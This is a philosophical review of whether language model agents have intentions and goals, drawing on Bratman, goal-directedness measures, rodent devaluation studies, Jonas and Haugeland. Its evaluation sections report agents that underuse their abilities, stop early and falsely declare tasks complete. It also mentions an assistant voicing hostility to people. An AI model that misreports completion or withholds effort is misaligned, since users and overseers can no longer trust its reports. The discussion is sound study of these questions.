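Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice because the payment page freezes and they press the button again. The owner asks a language model agent to fix it. The agent looks through the code and writes a plan to give each order its own number, make the payment code ignore any number it has already charged, and then run the tests.

Bratman's first requirement is that a plan should raise questions about how to carry it out, and the agent does well on this. Once it has chosen to use order numbers, it has to find out which files create orders and where to record which orders have been charged. It searches the code, makes the changes, reads an error message and tries again. None of these tasks would have arisen if it had chosen to switch off the button after one press. The agent's overall goal is derived, since the owner set it, but much of what people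 intend at work also starts with somebody else's request.

The plan should also rule out options that conflict with it. Suppose the agent finds a way to speed up the page by creating a new order number for every press of the button. This would defeat the repair, because the second press would look like a new order. An agent committed to its plan would drop the idea without weighing the time saved. But it might also drop the idea because the model learned in training to avoid such shortcuts. A developer could check by returning the agent to the same point, deleting the plan from its working notes and running it again. If the agent now takes the shortcut, the plan was probably the reason it didn't before.

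Resistance to reconsideration is the hardest requirement to assess. The agent rereads its notes before each step, so a written plan can go on guiding it for hours, but the requirement also concerns what would make it reconsider. The agent should think again if it discovers that the bank already blocks repeated payments, but not because the owner mentions in passing that another shop switches off its button. Language models can respond very differently to small changes in wording, so a stray remark might well be enough to make it start afresh. The plan also disappears at the end of the session unless the developers have given the agent lasting memory. That doesn't rule out an intention, since the courier's intention to deliver the pump also ends when he hands it over.

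On Bratman's account, the agent has something close to an intention, although its commitment may be fragile. Whether it has an intention depends on whether its plan is based on beliefs and aims, and philosophers disagree about that.

### What goes on inside the model

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) divide this question in two. They ask whether models have internal states that represent the world, and whether models have stable dispositions to act. They think the evidence for representation is strong.

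Their main example is a small language model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The researchers who built it gave it neither the rules nor a picture of the board, but it learned to produce legal moves. They then trained a probe, a separate program, to identify from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. But it might have been reconstructing the board from a record of the moves, so the researchers also tested whether the model used the information. When they altered the activity that seemed to stand for a square, the model's moves changed to suit the altered board. The model also did equally well on games that began with an opening move left out of its training, which showed that it had not just memorised games.

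The Othello model also shows that representation is weak evidence of intention. It keeps track of the board, but it learned only to continue lists of moves, and there is no sign that it is trying to win. On Davidson's account, it may have something like beliefs but no desire to go with them.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that speakers' intentions are needed to fix the meaning of any expression, and that models have none of the right kind. If a woman says a bat is stuck in the window, for example, her intention determines whether she means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye do not think models have even the beliefs they would need to mean what they write. On their account, a model could have the right kind of intention without reflecting on its words. It would be enough for a representation of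 the animal, say, to explain why the model wrote "bat".

They doubt that a model has such a representation. Before a model processes any text, software breaks it into short strings of characters and gives each a number. The same number stands for "bat" in a sentence about caves and in one about cricket. Training then adjusts the model to predict which string comes next. They conclude that if a model intends anything, it intends to predict the next string.

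This argument seems to overlook two things. First, a model starts with the same list of numbers for "bat" wherever the word appears, but as Goldstein and Levinstein explain, each layer of the network then updates that list using the surrounding words. By the later layers, the list for a bat in a cave can differ from the list for a bat in a cricket match. Second, developers also train models to do more than predict text. An agent that is rewarded in training when its repairs work has learned from results as well as from text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that lists of numbers still have no meaning in themselves, however well they separate the two bats. They point out that if everyone used English words with the same grammar but entirely different meanings, a model trained on the same strings would be exactly the same.

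Experiments could provide some evidence that a state inside the repair agent is about the double charge. Researchers could look for a state that tracks the double charge itself, even when the wording or programming language changes, and test whether altering that state alters the repair. This would not persuade someone who thinks that a state's causes and effects can never settle what it is about. But if intending does not depend on language, an agent that means nothing by its words might still intend to repair a program. It is also possible that an agent's words have meaning even though it has no intentions. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) defends the view that chatbots' words are meaningful, but criticises Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who hold that ChatGPT is a full mental agent, for not explaining what its communicative intentions could be.

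### Whether patterns of behaviour are enough

Interpretationism makes much of this dispute unnecessary. Like Dennett's intentional stance, it holds that having beliefs, desires and intentions is a matter of behaving in ways that they explain well. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) gives three tests of a good explanation. Its predictions should be accurate, cover a wide range of circumstances, and be easy for people to derive. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is a poor explanation, because nobody can say independently when the apple will want this. Saying that someone buys coffee because she wants some is a better one, because it suggests that she will not buy a fifth cup and that she may be back tomorrow.

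Language models do fairly well on these tests. If a model is told that Lu is a professor of French history, it will answer that Lu does research, teaches students and reads French. A complete explanation of that answer would cover the model's training and billions of connection strengths, and nobody could use it to make a quick prediction. It is much easier to say that the model believes Lu is a professor. For the same reason, a programmer watching the repair agent will predict its next edit better from its plan than from its code.

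Lederman and Mahowald add an argument based on invented names. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure and describe them under a made-up name. It described "Marion Starlight", who took part in the French Revolution, oversaw the Terror and died on the scaffold. The description plainly fits Robespierre. If a language model is only a kind of library, its words should get their meaning from the texts it was trained on, but no text had used that name for Robespierre. On a standard theory, introducing a name requires intending to refer to someone with it. Lederman and Mahowald take this as some evidence that models have intentions, but they admit that a sceptic could deny that the name refers to anybody. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would presumably say that readers supply the reference themselves.

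Inconsistency would count against the interpretationists, though they can tolerate some of it, since people also misspeak and misremember. But if a model gave wildly different answers whenever someone asked about Lu, we could no longer predict anything by saying that it had beliefs about Lu. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) has already found some inconsistency. It compared what models said about how the people they were simulating would behave with what the models did when playing those people. The two often failed to match, even when the stated beliefs were plausible.

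Goldstein and Levinstein consider this kind of instability perhaps the most serious threat to the idea that models have minds. They think coding agents' success on long projects has strengthened the case that models have aims but has not settled it. An agent's apparent aims may come from a mix of its original training, later fine-tuning, the developer's instructions and the user's request, with no clear order of priority among them. One reply they consider is that each session creates a separate agent with its own aims, so an instance playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poem that another instance wrote yesterday. The other is that a single stable aim, such as pleasing the user, explains all the different behaviour, and that models do not always say what they believe.

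The first reply fits Bratman's account well enough, because the roles he gives intentions need only last as long as the project. The second is risky without independent evidence, since it could explain away any inconsistency as a lie. Giving an agent the same task in many different wordings could test both replies. Goldstein and Levinstein would like to see this kind of research, and it should also matter to interpretationists. The case for intentions would be much stronger if the repair agent pursued the same plan through most of the variations, and weaker if it kept changing plans for no good reason, however well it wrote code.

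*AI Wellbeing* (2025) notes that, according to some philosophers, having a belief or desire partly consists in being disposed to have conscious experiences. On those views, steady behaviour alone would never be enough for a machine to have beliefs or desires. Another possibility is that our existing words fit machines poorly. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that people find it less controversial to say that an AI system has goals than that it has beliefs, because goals do not so obviously require a mind. It suggests that researchers may need to devise more precise categories.

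### Role play and unity of purpose

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), by the computer scientist Murray Shanahan and his co-authors, offers a different explanation of why chatbots seem to have aims. It compares a chatbot to an actor. The underlying model has learned from a vast range of human writing and can continue a conversation in the voice of many characters. The paper describes this as "role-play all the way down", because the wants a character appears to have don't express any wants of the model's.

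*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) looked for the training texts that had most affected an early AI assistant when it talked like a machine hostile to people. For the larger model in the study, almost all of these texts were articles about the dangers of powerful AI. This is some evidence that the assistant was imitating what it had read about such machines, though the study notes that many mechanisms could produce role play. Even if the character did come from those articles, that would not show whether it now controls what the system does.

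The role-play objection is weaker for agents that can act. An actor who plays a thief on stage steals nothing, but if he plays the same part in a real clothes shop and walks out with a coat, he has taken the coat. Shanahan and his co-authors acknowledge that once a chatbot can send emails, the distinction between acting for itself and only playing at it "starts to look a little moot". Similarly, the repair agent may only be playing a diligent programmer, but it still changes the shop's code by following the plan it produces in that role.

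The remaining objection is about whose intention it is. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), Shanahan allows that an agent can fulfil its intentions and meet its goals, but denies that these reflect any needs or desires of its own, even a desire to help the user. He thinks that a longer life and a lasting memory might narrow the gap between playing a part and having real desires. So he should give some weight to evidence that an agent kept the same aims for months, even when users tried to talk it into another character. Evidence that a single sentence could turn the agent from a diligent programmer into a careless one would support his view.

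Nicholas Shea (2025) approaches this question of ownership through the way an agent's goals fit together. *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* argues that something good at reaching each of its goals is still not much of an agent if it pursues them in ways that defeat one another. In Shea's example, a person at a buffet who wants to eat a lot and also wants his friends' respect has to weigh these goals against each other in a fairly stable way. If he holds back for the sake of his friends and then gorges himself a minute later, he undermines what he has just done.

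Interpretationism already implies that a system's goals must work together, because behaviour that keeps undoing itself is hard to explain by any set of goals. But researchers who look for representations inside a system could find ten real goals in a network and nothing that settles which matters more. Shea therefore thinks they should also look for mechanisms that keep the goals in balance. He adds that this need grows as systems become more sophisticated, because a system with more ways of choosing what to do has more ways of working against itself.

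The repair agent has at least two goals to balance, fixing the fault and leaving other people's code undisturbed. If it spent an hour avoiding a change to a file that other programmers share, then rewrote the same file to save a minute, it might still fix the fault, but it would show little unity of purpose. A developer could give the agent many tasks that trade speed against disruption and see whether it strikes roughly the same balance each time. Shea treats unity of purpose as a matter of degree and doesn't expect perfection, since people are often quite incoherent too.

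## How can pursuit of a goal be told apart from capability?

If the repair agent fails to stop the double charges, it may have been unable to find the fault, or it may have had the ability and not used it. Success is also ambiguous, because a system can keep producing a result out of routine after the result no longer serves a purpose. Psychologists who study animals faced the same problem and solved it by changing the value of what the animal was working for while leaving its abilities unchanged.

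### Putting a rat off its food

A hungry rat that gets food by pressing a lever soon presses it often. It may press because it expects and wants the food. Or the food may have strengthened a reflex, so that being in the box with the lever now triggers pressing automatically. Both explanations predict frequent pressing, so counting presses doesn't show which is correct.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, found a way to tell pursuit of a goal apart from capability. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food, and also gave them a second kind regardless of what they did. They then made one group ill after eating the lever's food, which put the rats off it, and used the same method to put a control group off the free food. When the rats returned to the lever, those with an aversion to its food pressed less than the control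 group. Later tests showed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so the difference in pressing depended on which food the lever produced.

During the test the lever produced no food. If pellets had still arrived, the rats might have pressed, tasted something disgusting and stopped, which could equally be explained by a reflex that bad experiences weaken. Without pellets, a rat can press less only by combining two things it learned at different times: that the lever produces this food and that this food is now disgusting. A drop in pressing therefore marks a goal-directed action. If the rat presses as much as before, although it would refuse the pellet if offered one, psychologists call the pressing a habit. Both kinds of rat work the lever equally well. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) reviews later research that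 uses the same design.

Practice can turn a goal-directed action into a habit, but other factors matter too. In experiments from Bouton's laboratory, rats could earn food only while a tone played. When they could earn food during about half of the tones, they pressed less after the food was devalued, even after 66 sessions and roughly a thousand rewarded presses. When they could earn food during every tone, pressing became a habit. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to what they are doing once the reward is predictable. A habit can also become goal-directed again if the rat moves to a new setting or receives unexpected rewards. The test result therefore applies to a particular action at a particular time, rather than to the animal in general.

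A rat that does not change its behaviour is harder to interpret. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* reports that rats ignored devaluation after 31 training sessions, as expected, but also after only two or eight. Rats with 16 sessions did respond to it. Two sessions are too few to form a well-practised habit, and the least experienced rats may not have learned which action brings the food. A drop in pressing needs checking too, because the animal may just be full. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, the mice drank either the flavour they had worked for or a different one before each test, and the experimenters confirmed that they drank similar amounts of both. Mice with limited training still pressed less after drinking the flavour they had worked for.

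Experimenters can run a similar test on a language model agent by changing its instructions halfway through a task. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had agents manage a simulated share portfolio in which they could pursue profit or low emissions but not both. For the first 15 steps, the goal in the system prompt, which holds a model's standing instructions, was to maximise profit. The researchers then changed the goal to low emissions without sending a message to announce it. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept buying for profit, much as a rat with a habit keeps pressing the lever. The comparison is imperfect, because the rat has certainly tasted the bad food, whereas the model may not have detected the change in its instructions. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons at length before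 acting was much better at switching.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

The devaluation test gives a yes-or-no result for one action and one outcome. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes a numerical score based on Dennett's intentional stance. The score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), measures how much better than chance we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it is optimising a utility function U, which assigns a value to each outcome.

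Their example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid, with cheese to its left or right. U gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The hypothesis that the mouse is optimising U is still too vague to test, because mice can be more or less good at finding cheese. MacDermott and his co-authors therefore make a separate prediction for every level of success the mouse could have. Out of all the ways of behaving that would reach a given level, they choose the most random, which is the one with maximum entropy. This keeps them from assuming anything about the mouse except how strongly the cheese affects its choices. The score comes from whichever prediction fits the mouse best:

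MEG = average of [log(probability the best prediction gave to the chosen action) − log(1 ÷ number of options)]

For a series of decisions, the terms for each decision are added together before averaging over the possible runs.

Suppose that the mouse takes the cheese side 90 per cent of the time. The best prediction then gives that side a probability of 0.9. Using logarithms to base 2, which measure information in bits, the score is:

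(0.9 × log₂ 0.9) + (0.1 × log₂ 0.1) − log₂ 0.5 ≈ −0.47 + 1 = 0.53 bits

A mouse that always found the cheese would score 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two options, and a mouse that chose at random would score 0. A mouse that found the cheese 80 per cent of the time would score 0.28 bits, or 0.19 with natural logarithms, which MacDermott and colleagues use. The score falls quickly as the mouse makes mistakes because its behaviour soon becomes hard to distinguish from guessing.

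Doubling every value in U does not change the score, which is sensible because the units are arbitrary. If nothing the mouse does can affect U, the score is zero. A mouse that avoids the cheese 90 per cent of the time also scores 0.53 bits, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese's position. MacDermott and his co-authors note that they could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

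When the goal is unknown, a computer can search many utility functions for the one that best predicts behaviour. MacDermott and his co-authors tried this on simulated agents walking to a target near a cliff while wind blew them off course. As the researchers enlarged the target, the agents' scores for the goal of reaching it fell, because it was easier to reach by luck. But the best score among all the candidate goals stayed high, because the agents always headed for the nearest part of the target, and that narrower goal predicted their routes very well.

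The answer also depends on which outcomes the researcher considers. Any completely predictable system gets the maximum score if its own movements count as the outcome, because some utility function ranks exactly those movements highest. The paper therefore advises against scoring a language model by the text it produces. For the repair agent, a better outcome to measure would be whether customers still pay twice.

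MEG also doesn't separate the mouse's interest in cheese from its ability to find it. A mouse with a blocked nose might try hard and still choose correctly only 60 per cent of the time, which would give it a score of 0.03 bits. A better measure of effort would account for how well that mouse could have done.

### Ability that goes unused

Tom Everitt, who worked on MEG, later helped to develop a measure that does this. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". Their formula compares a model's return, meaning its total reward on a task, with what it would have earned by acting at random and by using its abilities fully:

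goal-directedness = (actual return − random return) ÷ (full-capability return − random return)

Suppose a model has to build tall towers. Its towers average 16 centimetres. Towers of randomly chosen blocks would average 15, and the model could average 17 if it made full use of its abilities. Its score is (16 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15) = 0.5. A less capable model that could average at most 16 centimetres would score 1 for the same towers.

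The difficult part is working out how well a model could have done. In one task, Everitt and colleagues gave models three, four or five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and asked them to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. The models could measure a block as often as they liked, but each measurement contained a random error, typically about a tenth of the block's height. In a separate test, the researchers asked the same models only to estimate the height of a single block, and recorded their errors. They then simulated the tower task 10,000 times with errors of that size, each time choosing the two blocks that seemed tallest. They used the average height of the simulated towers to show how well the model would have done if it had measured as carefully as it did in the single-block test.

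Other tasks tested thinking and carrying out plans. In one, the models had to divide blocks of known heights into two towers as close to equal in height as possible. Another version also had them build the towers, while the program replaced a fifth of their actions with random ones and sometimes interrupted them with passages from Wikipedia. A final task combined measuring, planning and building. For each task, the researchers separately tested the skills it required, such as thinking of arrangements and comparing their heights, and used the results to simulate how well a model would do if it fully used those skills.

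They ran these tests in March and April 2025 on three Gemini models from Google DeepMind, three GPT models from OpenAI and two Claude models from Anthropic. Most of the eight underused their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using them fully. Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was one step in a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and built a poor tower anyway. The two GPT-4 models were almost perfect at building an arrangement specified for them, but did no better than the others when they also had to choose the arrangement.

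The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each of them. The order was also similar for most models in a task where the tower kept falling and they could choose whether to rebuild it. Encouragement had only a modest effect. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when the researchers told it to "really go for it" and worse ones when they told it that its answer did not matter. Even with encouragement, it fell well short of what its measuring skills would have allowed.

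A model can score low for reasons other than a lack of effort. It might have had each skill but not known how to combine them, although, judging from the logs, most models seemed to understand what to do. Developers may also have trained it to keep its answers short and finish quickly, which would conflict with measuring a block 20 times. The score covers only the goal in the instructions, so a model that consistently pursued speed could still score low for building towers. The researchers also left out models that reason at length before answering, because these often made up the program's replies. Newer models have since replaced all eight, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

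### Newer agents that stop early

Evaluations from 2026 use longer tasks and more capable agents. Several record how much time or how many actions an agent had left when it stopped, though they do not calculate Everitt and colleagues' score. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on simulated business work, such as logistics and finance. On the largest tasks, 54 per cent of the agents that submitted a failed final answer had completed less than a quarter of their goals and still had more than half of their permitted tool calls left. On the smallest tasks, the figure was 2.4 per cent.

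The agents studied in *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) often stopped working when they could probably have improved their results. Seven models were run on 36 research-engineering tasks, and agents chose to stop in 66 per cent of the runs, typically after about a third of the time available. For each early stop, the researchers looked for other runs of the same model on the same task that had a similar score at that moment but kept going. These runs gained another 4.8 points out of 100 on average before the deadline, and 7.2 in a second set of tasks.

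The same data include models whose persistence did not match their ability. The two models that stopped earliest made the least progress for the time they had available, but ranked first and second for progress per hour worked. A benchmark that reports only final scores would make them look like the least capable models.

The reasons agents stop are less clear. In the research-engineering runs, 87 per cent of the agents that chose to stop claimed at the end that the work was complete, and only about a tenth of all runs included a check of the clock. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), which covers 17 models on long tasks in a computer terminal, attributes many early exits to agents' poor checking of their own work. If an agent wrongly believes that it has reached its goal, stopping is reasonable. The fault then lies in its ability to check, which a fair version of Everitt and colleagues'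 test would have to measure separately.

*BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that act on behalf of patients, also favours an explanation based on ability. In 71 per cent of 1,053 incomplete runs, the agent declared itself finished while required work remained. But agents failed mainly because they could not find a solution. When the researchers gave two models a safe plan, the models could usually carry it out.

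The share-trading experiments provide a stronger case of unused ability. Menon and colleagues put agents under pressure to abandon profit, for example with messages from stakeholders, and every newer model kept to its goal for 30 steps with only minor lapses. In another experiment, the models had to reduce emissions and then return to maximising profit, and some took over from a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, that had failed to switch back. Most of the newer models recognised the right goal and spent new money on profitable shares, but did not sell the environmental shares they had inherited. Their instructions were to use the whole budget, and they had corrected such mistakes completely in other settings, so they seem to have had the knowledge and skill they needed. Unclear instructions may still explain some of the lapses in these experiments, because more explicit wording helped certain models,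 especially GPT-5-mini.

### Inside a model that solves mazes

We cannot always tell a mistaken agent from an aimless one by behaviour alone. A man who searches the wrong cupboard for a cup because he misremembers where he put it is still looking for the cup. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to account for such mistakes by looking inside GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI. They gave it a written map of a grid with walls and asked it to move one square at a time to a goal square.

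The model chose the best move less often as the grids got larger and the walls denser. But rotating a grid, reflecting it, or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference. This suggests that the model was responding to the structure of the problem and not to accidental features of the layout.

In one set of 100 runs, the model had to collect a key to get through a locked door, and it reached the goal every time. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless and the task easier. The model still reached the goal in almost 99 per cent of runs, but it picked up the key in 17 per cent of them, and three-quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key. Lack of ability is not a very natural explanation for this, since the model had mastered the harder task. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from descriptions of games to associate keys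 with progress, and that its instructions did not always override the association. This would be closer to the rat's habit than to a second goal. An experimenter could test this by telling the model that keys are now harmful and seeing whether it still goes after them.

To find out what the model represented, the researchers trained probes on its internal activity just before it began to reason. For each square of the grid, a probe predicted whether the square held the model, the goal, a wall or open floor. The best kind of probe was right about 70 per cent of the time. It often missed walls, but it placed the model and the goal within about two squares of their true positions, even on the largest grids. The model therefore seems to have a rough but useful internal map of the grid.

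The researchers then judged the model's moves against this internal map instead of the real grid. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid would have been correct if the decoded map had been accurate. Many of the errors could therefore have come from an imprecise internal map. But some mistakes would match a wrong map by chance, since there are only four directions and often more than one is a good move. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better overall than they fitted the single most likely decoded map. The fit to the decoded map improved when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, though this also made it easier for a move to count as correct.

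Another set of probes tested for plans. After the model had finished reasoning, a probe could identify the model's next move 66 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Before the model reasoned, probes identified the next move less reliably than they did afterwards, but sequences of five or more moves slightly more reliably. Even so, the best probe got the first five moves right only 7 per cent of the time. Arghal and his co-authors suggest that the model starts with a broad outline of its route and then concentrates on the next step.

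These results are weaker evidence than those from the Othello model, whose moves changed when researchers altered its internal board. In the maze experiments, changing the activity in a single layer at the places where the probes had found the map had no effect. The researchers could alter the model's choices only by changing every layer at once, either at the description of the grid or immediately before the answer. The probes therefore show that information about the goal is present, but not that the model uses the particular states they read.

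### Whether any measure is objective

Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measure of goal-directedness is objective. They argue that a score only measures how well a researcher's formal model fits a system. Their first example is a mouse looking for cheese in a maze that has none. Every route is equally good, so a determined search may look the same as aimless wandering.

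MEG gives this mouse a score of zero, because nothing it does affects whether it gets cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that zero is also the highest score any mouse could get in that maze, so the score cannot show that this one has no interest in cheese. MacDermott and his co-authors could accept this, since they treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as evidence that there is none. Everitt and colleagues' formula gives no answer, because the random and full-capability returns are equal, which makes it zero divided by zero. The devaluation test does better, since Adams and Dickinson's rats were pressing a lever that no longer produced food, and the difference between the groups still showed what they had been pressing for.

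Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how specifically a goal should be described. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or anything that relieves its hunger. It may want to eat now, or to claim the cheese and eat it later. If the maze contains only one piece of cheese, all of these goals could produce the same behaviour.

Experiments can separate some of these descriptions, though there will always be finer ones that nobody has tested. Adams and Dickinson put rats off one food but not another, and showed that the rats were working for a particular food and not just for something to eat. MEG can compare two descriptions, as it did for the broad and narrow targets near the cliff, if the mouse faces choices where they imply different actions. Everitt and colleagues avoid much of the problem by setting the goal themselves and measuring towers in centimetres, but they learn little about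 any other goals the model has.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, proved that a similar problem arises even when the goal is known. They imagine a medical AI that has learned exactly how each treatment affects a group of patients and always tries to get the best result. Doctors now want to use it for patients who also take a drug that controls their blood pressure. Two different sets of beliefs about how blood pressure and the disease interact could explain everything the AI has done so far, but would lead it to choose opposite treatments for the new patients. In other cases, the existing data do rule out some of the actions the AI might take. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* observes that the problem is worse for language models, because researchers are often unsure about both a model's beliefs and its goals.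 With animals, they can at least assume an interest in things like food and safety.

Researchers who look inside a system still have to decide what counts as a goal. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, trained a classifier to recognise goal-directed networks from their internal activity. For language models, they treated training as more goal-directed if it gave feedback on only one word or part of a word in each text, and as less goal-directed if it gave feedback on all of them. The classifier could usually tell which training a model had received, even on a new set of mathematics problems. This shows that the classifier can recognise a kind of training, but not whether that training makes a model more goal-directed.

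Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals leave a recognisable trace, because different networks can pursue the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier could not identify a network's task from its connection strengths. This counts against a universal detector of goals. It is less of a problem for Arghal and colleagues, who trained their probes on a single model's activity and already knew what it was supposed to be doing. Still, a goal may depend partly on things outside the system. For example, a mouse that has learned to look for something yellow may be after cheese, but a probe might detect only that it is looking for something yellow.

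The last difficulty for both MEG and the formula from Everitt and colleagues is that they need some standard of good performance, which is hard to calculate when agents interact, as most do. If two mice can see each other, the best move for each may depend on what the other is about to do. When one walks away from the cheese, the other has to decide whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Calculating the best strategy quickly becomes impractical as the number of possible decisions grows.

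An experimenter could simplify the problem by replacing one mouse with a robot that follows a fixed rule. The robot would then be part of the maze, and either score would apply to the remaining mouse. This is easy to arrange with language models, but the result might not hold with a different partner. The devaluation test doesn't require calculating the best strategy, so an experimenter could make one mouse lose its appetite for cheese and leave its rival hungry. Even then, the mouse that no longer wanted cheese might keep running for it just to follow the other.

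Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to put many agents in a realistic simulation and watch their behaviour develop, without first deciding what goals the agents have. They also accept that existing measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. A score that depends on assumptions need not be arbitrary, because two researchers who agree on U, the available actions and the outcomes to count will calculate the same MEG score for the same mouse. They can also check whether the goal they attributed to the mouse predicts what it does next.

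The harder problem is that good measures can give conflicting results for the same animal. During training, a rat with a strong habit presses its lever so reliably that assuming it is after food predicts its behaviour very well, and MEG would give it a high score. The devaluation test, however, would show no goal behind the pressing. MacDermott and colleagues recognise that a goal can fit behaviour in some circumstances but not in others, and they suggest that changing the circumstances experimentally might identify the real goal. Putting the rat off its food is such an experiment, so it gives better evidence of what the rat is after than any amount of successful lever-pressing.

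## Must something matter to a system for its goals to be its own?

Adams and Dickinson could change what their rats worked for because food matters to a rat. The researchers who switched a trading agent from profit to low emissions could not rely on anything mattering to the agent, so they rewrote its instructions. Some philosophers think this difference determines whose goal a system is pursuing. On their view, a goal belongs to a system only if something matters to that system, so a machine to which nothing matters can only carry out somebody else's goals.

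### Jonas on need

The philosopher Hans Jonas made this case in a 1953 critique of cybernetics. He was answering a claim from ten years earlier that purpose consists of feedback. Jonas accepted that feedback explains how a torpedo reaches a ship, but denied that it explains why reaching the ship is an end for anyone.

Jonas imagined a human pilot steering the torpedo towards a ship. The purpose is the pilot's, and nobody would attribute it to the rudder. He then imagined replacing the pilot with a device that detects the ship and turns the rudder towards it. The device does the pilot's steering, but it is one more mechanical part, and Jonas saw no reason to think that it takes over the pilot's purpose as well. In his view, the torpedo as a whole doesn't acquire the purpose either, although it serves one.

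According to Jonas, an animal differs from the torpedo in having needs. A fox has senses and muscles, much as the torpedo has microphones and a rudder, but the fox also has to eat. Jonas traced this need to metabolism. Petrol passes through a car's engine and leaves its parts as they were, whereas a fox's body constantly breaks down and rebuilds itself from food. The fox exists only as long as this continues, so it dies without food, while a car without petrol can stand unused until somebody fills it up. Jonas called the organism's condition "needful freedom". An organism is free of any particular matter, since it replaces all of it in time, but it always needs more.

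The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Feedback explains how a system reaches a certain state.
2. A system can reach a state reliably without that state being an end for the system.
3. A state is an end for a system only if the system has needs that give it a concern with how things turn out.
4. Only something that must keep renewing itself in order to exist has needs.
5. A torpedo does not have to renew itself, so the end it reaches is not its own.

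The argument depends mainly on steps 3 and 4, and Jonas did not think science could establish them. He imagined a perfect mathematician who knew the path of every particle but had no body. The mathematician would see molecules passing through a region of space, but no individual trying to stay alive. Jonas thought people see the individual because they are alive and have felt need themselves.

Critics have called Jonas's view anthropomorphic. In *Projection or encounter?*, Hverven and Netland (2021) defend him against part of this charge. They argue that scientists leave purpose out of their explanations as a rule of method, so its absence from physics is not a finding about nature. Anyone who argues that all purpose is an illusion is trying to convince people, which is a purpose. And if people have purposes, evolution makes it unlikely that they are the only organisms that do. But Hverven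 and Netland find that Jonas left one problem unsolved, because he credited other creatures with purpose and an inner life according to how closely they resemble humans. That resemblance is an unreliable guide to whether a machine has either, since a machine may resemble people only in its conversation.

### Haugeland on giving a damn

The American philosopher John Haugeland wrote in *Understanding Natural Language* (1979) that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI* retells one of his examples, about a friend who kept a white rat. The rat usually followed her around the campus, but one day a dog frightened it and it ran up the leg of her jeans. Any movement might have crushed it, so she sheepishly let down her jeans and pulled it out, and passers-by applauded.

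Haugeland argued that a computer would have to care about who it was before it could really read a story. One of his examples was translating "sheepish" into German, which has several words for it, some closer to "stupid" and some closer to "bashful". To choose correctly, a translator has to see that the friend in the story was embarrassed. Haugeland thought that only someone with a sense of self that an awkward moment can damage could understand embarrassment.

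Current language models translate stories like this one and explain why they are funny. Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, accepts that models now meet the other challenges Haugeland set, such as using common sense and following a plot, but still thinks they do not understand what they write. Lemelin holds that caring changes the nature of the other abilities rather than adding one more to them. A biologist studying cell division pays attention to what she observes and to the standards of her field, because getting it right matters to her work, her self-respect and her place among colleagues. A model can produce the same correct description without having any of this at stake.

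Haugeland gave an example of something he thought a machine that didn't care could not do, and machines now do it. Unless these machines care, the example no longer supports his view. Lemelin defends a claim about what understanding is, which better performance could not refute. That claim may still be true, but anyone who wants to test whether machines care will need a different sign.

### Norms from staying alive

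The enactivists, who think that minds grow out of the activity by which organisms keep themselves going, developed Jonas's idea. Evan Thompson used the example of bacteria swimming towards sugar. Sugar is food only because of how the bacterium lives, so the bacterium's way of life creates a standard by which some places are better than others. When *E. coli* swims towards a molecule it cannot digest, it makes a mistake by its own standard and not merely by an observer's.

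Ezequiel Di Paolo noticed a gap in this reasoning. A cell that only makes itself until it falls apart is either alive or dead, and no living condition is better for it than another. He therefore added adaptivity, an organism's ability to register that conditions are approaching the limit of what it can survive and to act before they reach it.

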